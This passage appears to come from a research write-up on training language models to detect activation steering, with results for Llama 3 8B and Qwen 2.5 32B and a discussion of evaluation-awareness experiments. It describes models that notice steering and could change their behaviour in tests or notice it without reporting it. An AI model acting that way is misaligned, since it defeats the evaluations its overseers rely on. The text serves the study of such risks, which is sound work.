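| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 / 43.3 | 33.0 / 42.6 |

Every model became easier to steer after it was trained to detect steering. This is partly because the original models often wrote nonsense under strong steering, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer that the vector favoured. The training also increased the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23%, even without steering. None of the training rewarded models for resisting steering, so the results don't rule out that they could learn to resist it too.

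A model that detects steering could undermine experiments on evaluation awareness even if it can't resist the vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa point out that researchers such as Hua and colleagues (2025) steer models to suppress evaluation awareness, and that a model that notices could adjust its behaviour. Noticing the steering would also be a strong clue that the model is in a test, so the experiment could create the suspicion it was meant to remove.

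This risk seems small for the models Lindsey tested. The 20% success rate came from a prompt that described injections and asked about them, which a safety test would not do. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injected concept. Newer models may be better at noticing steering, and a model could also notice it without reporting it.

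Researchers can check for this problem by comparing steering with changes to the test itself, such as more realistic prompts, which leave nothing in the activations to detect. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario, and that removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models. If an agent misbehaves more after both steering and such a change, damage from the vector is a less likely explanation.
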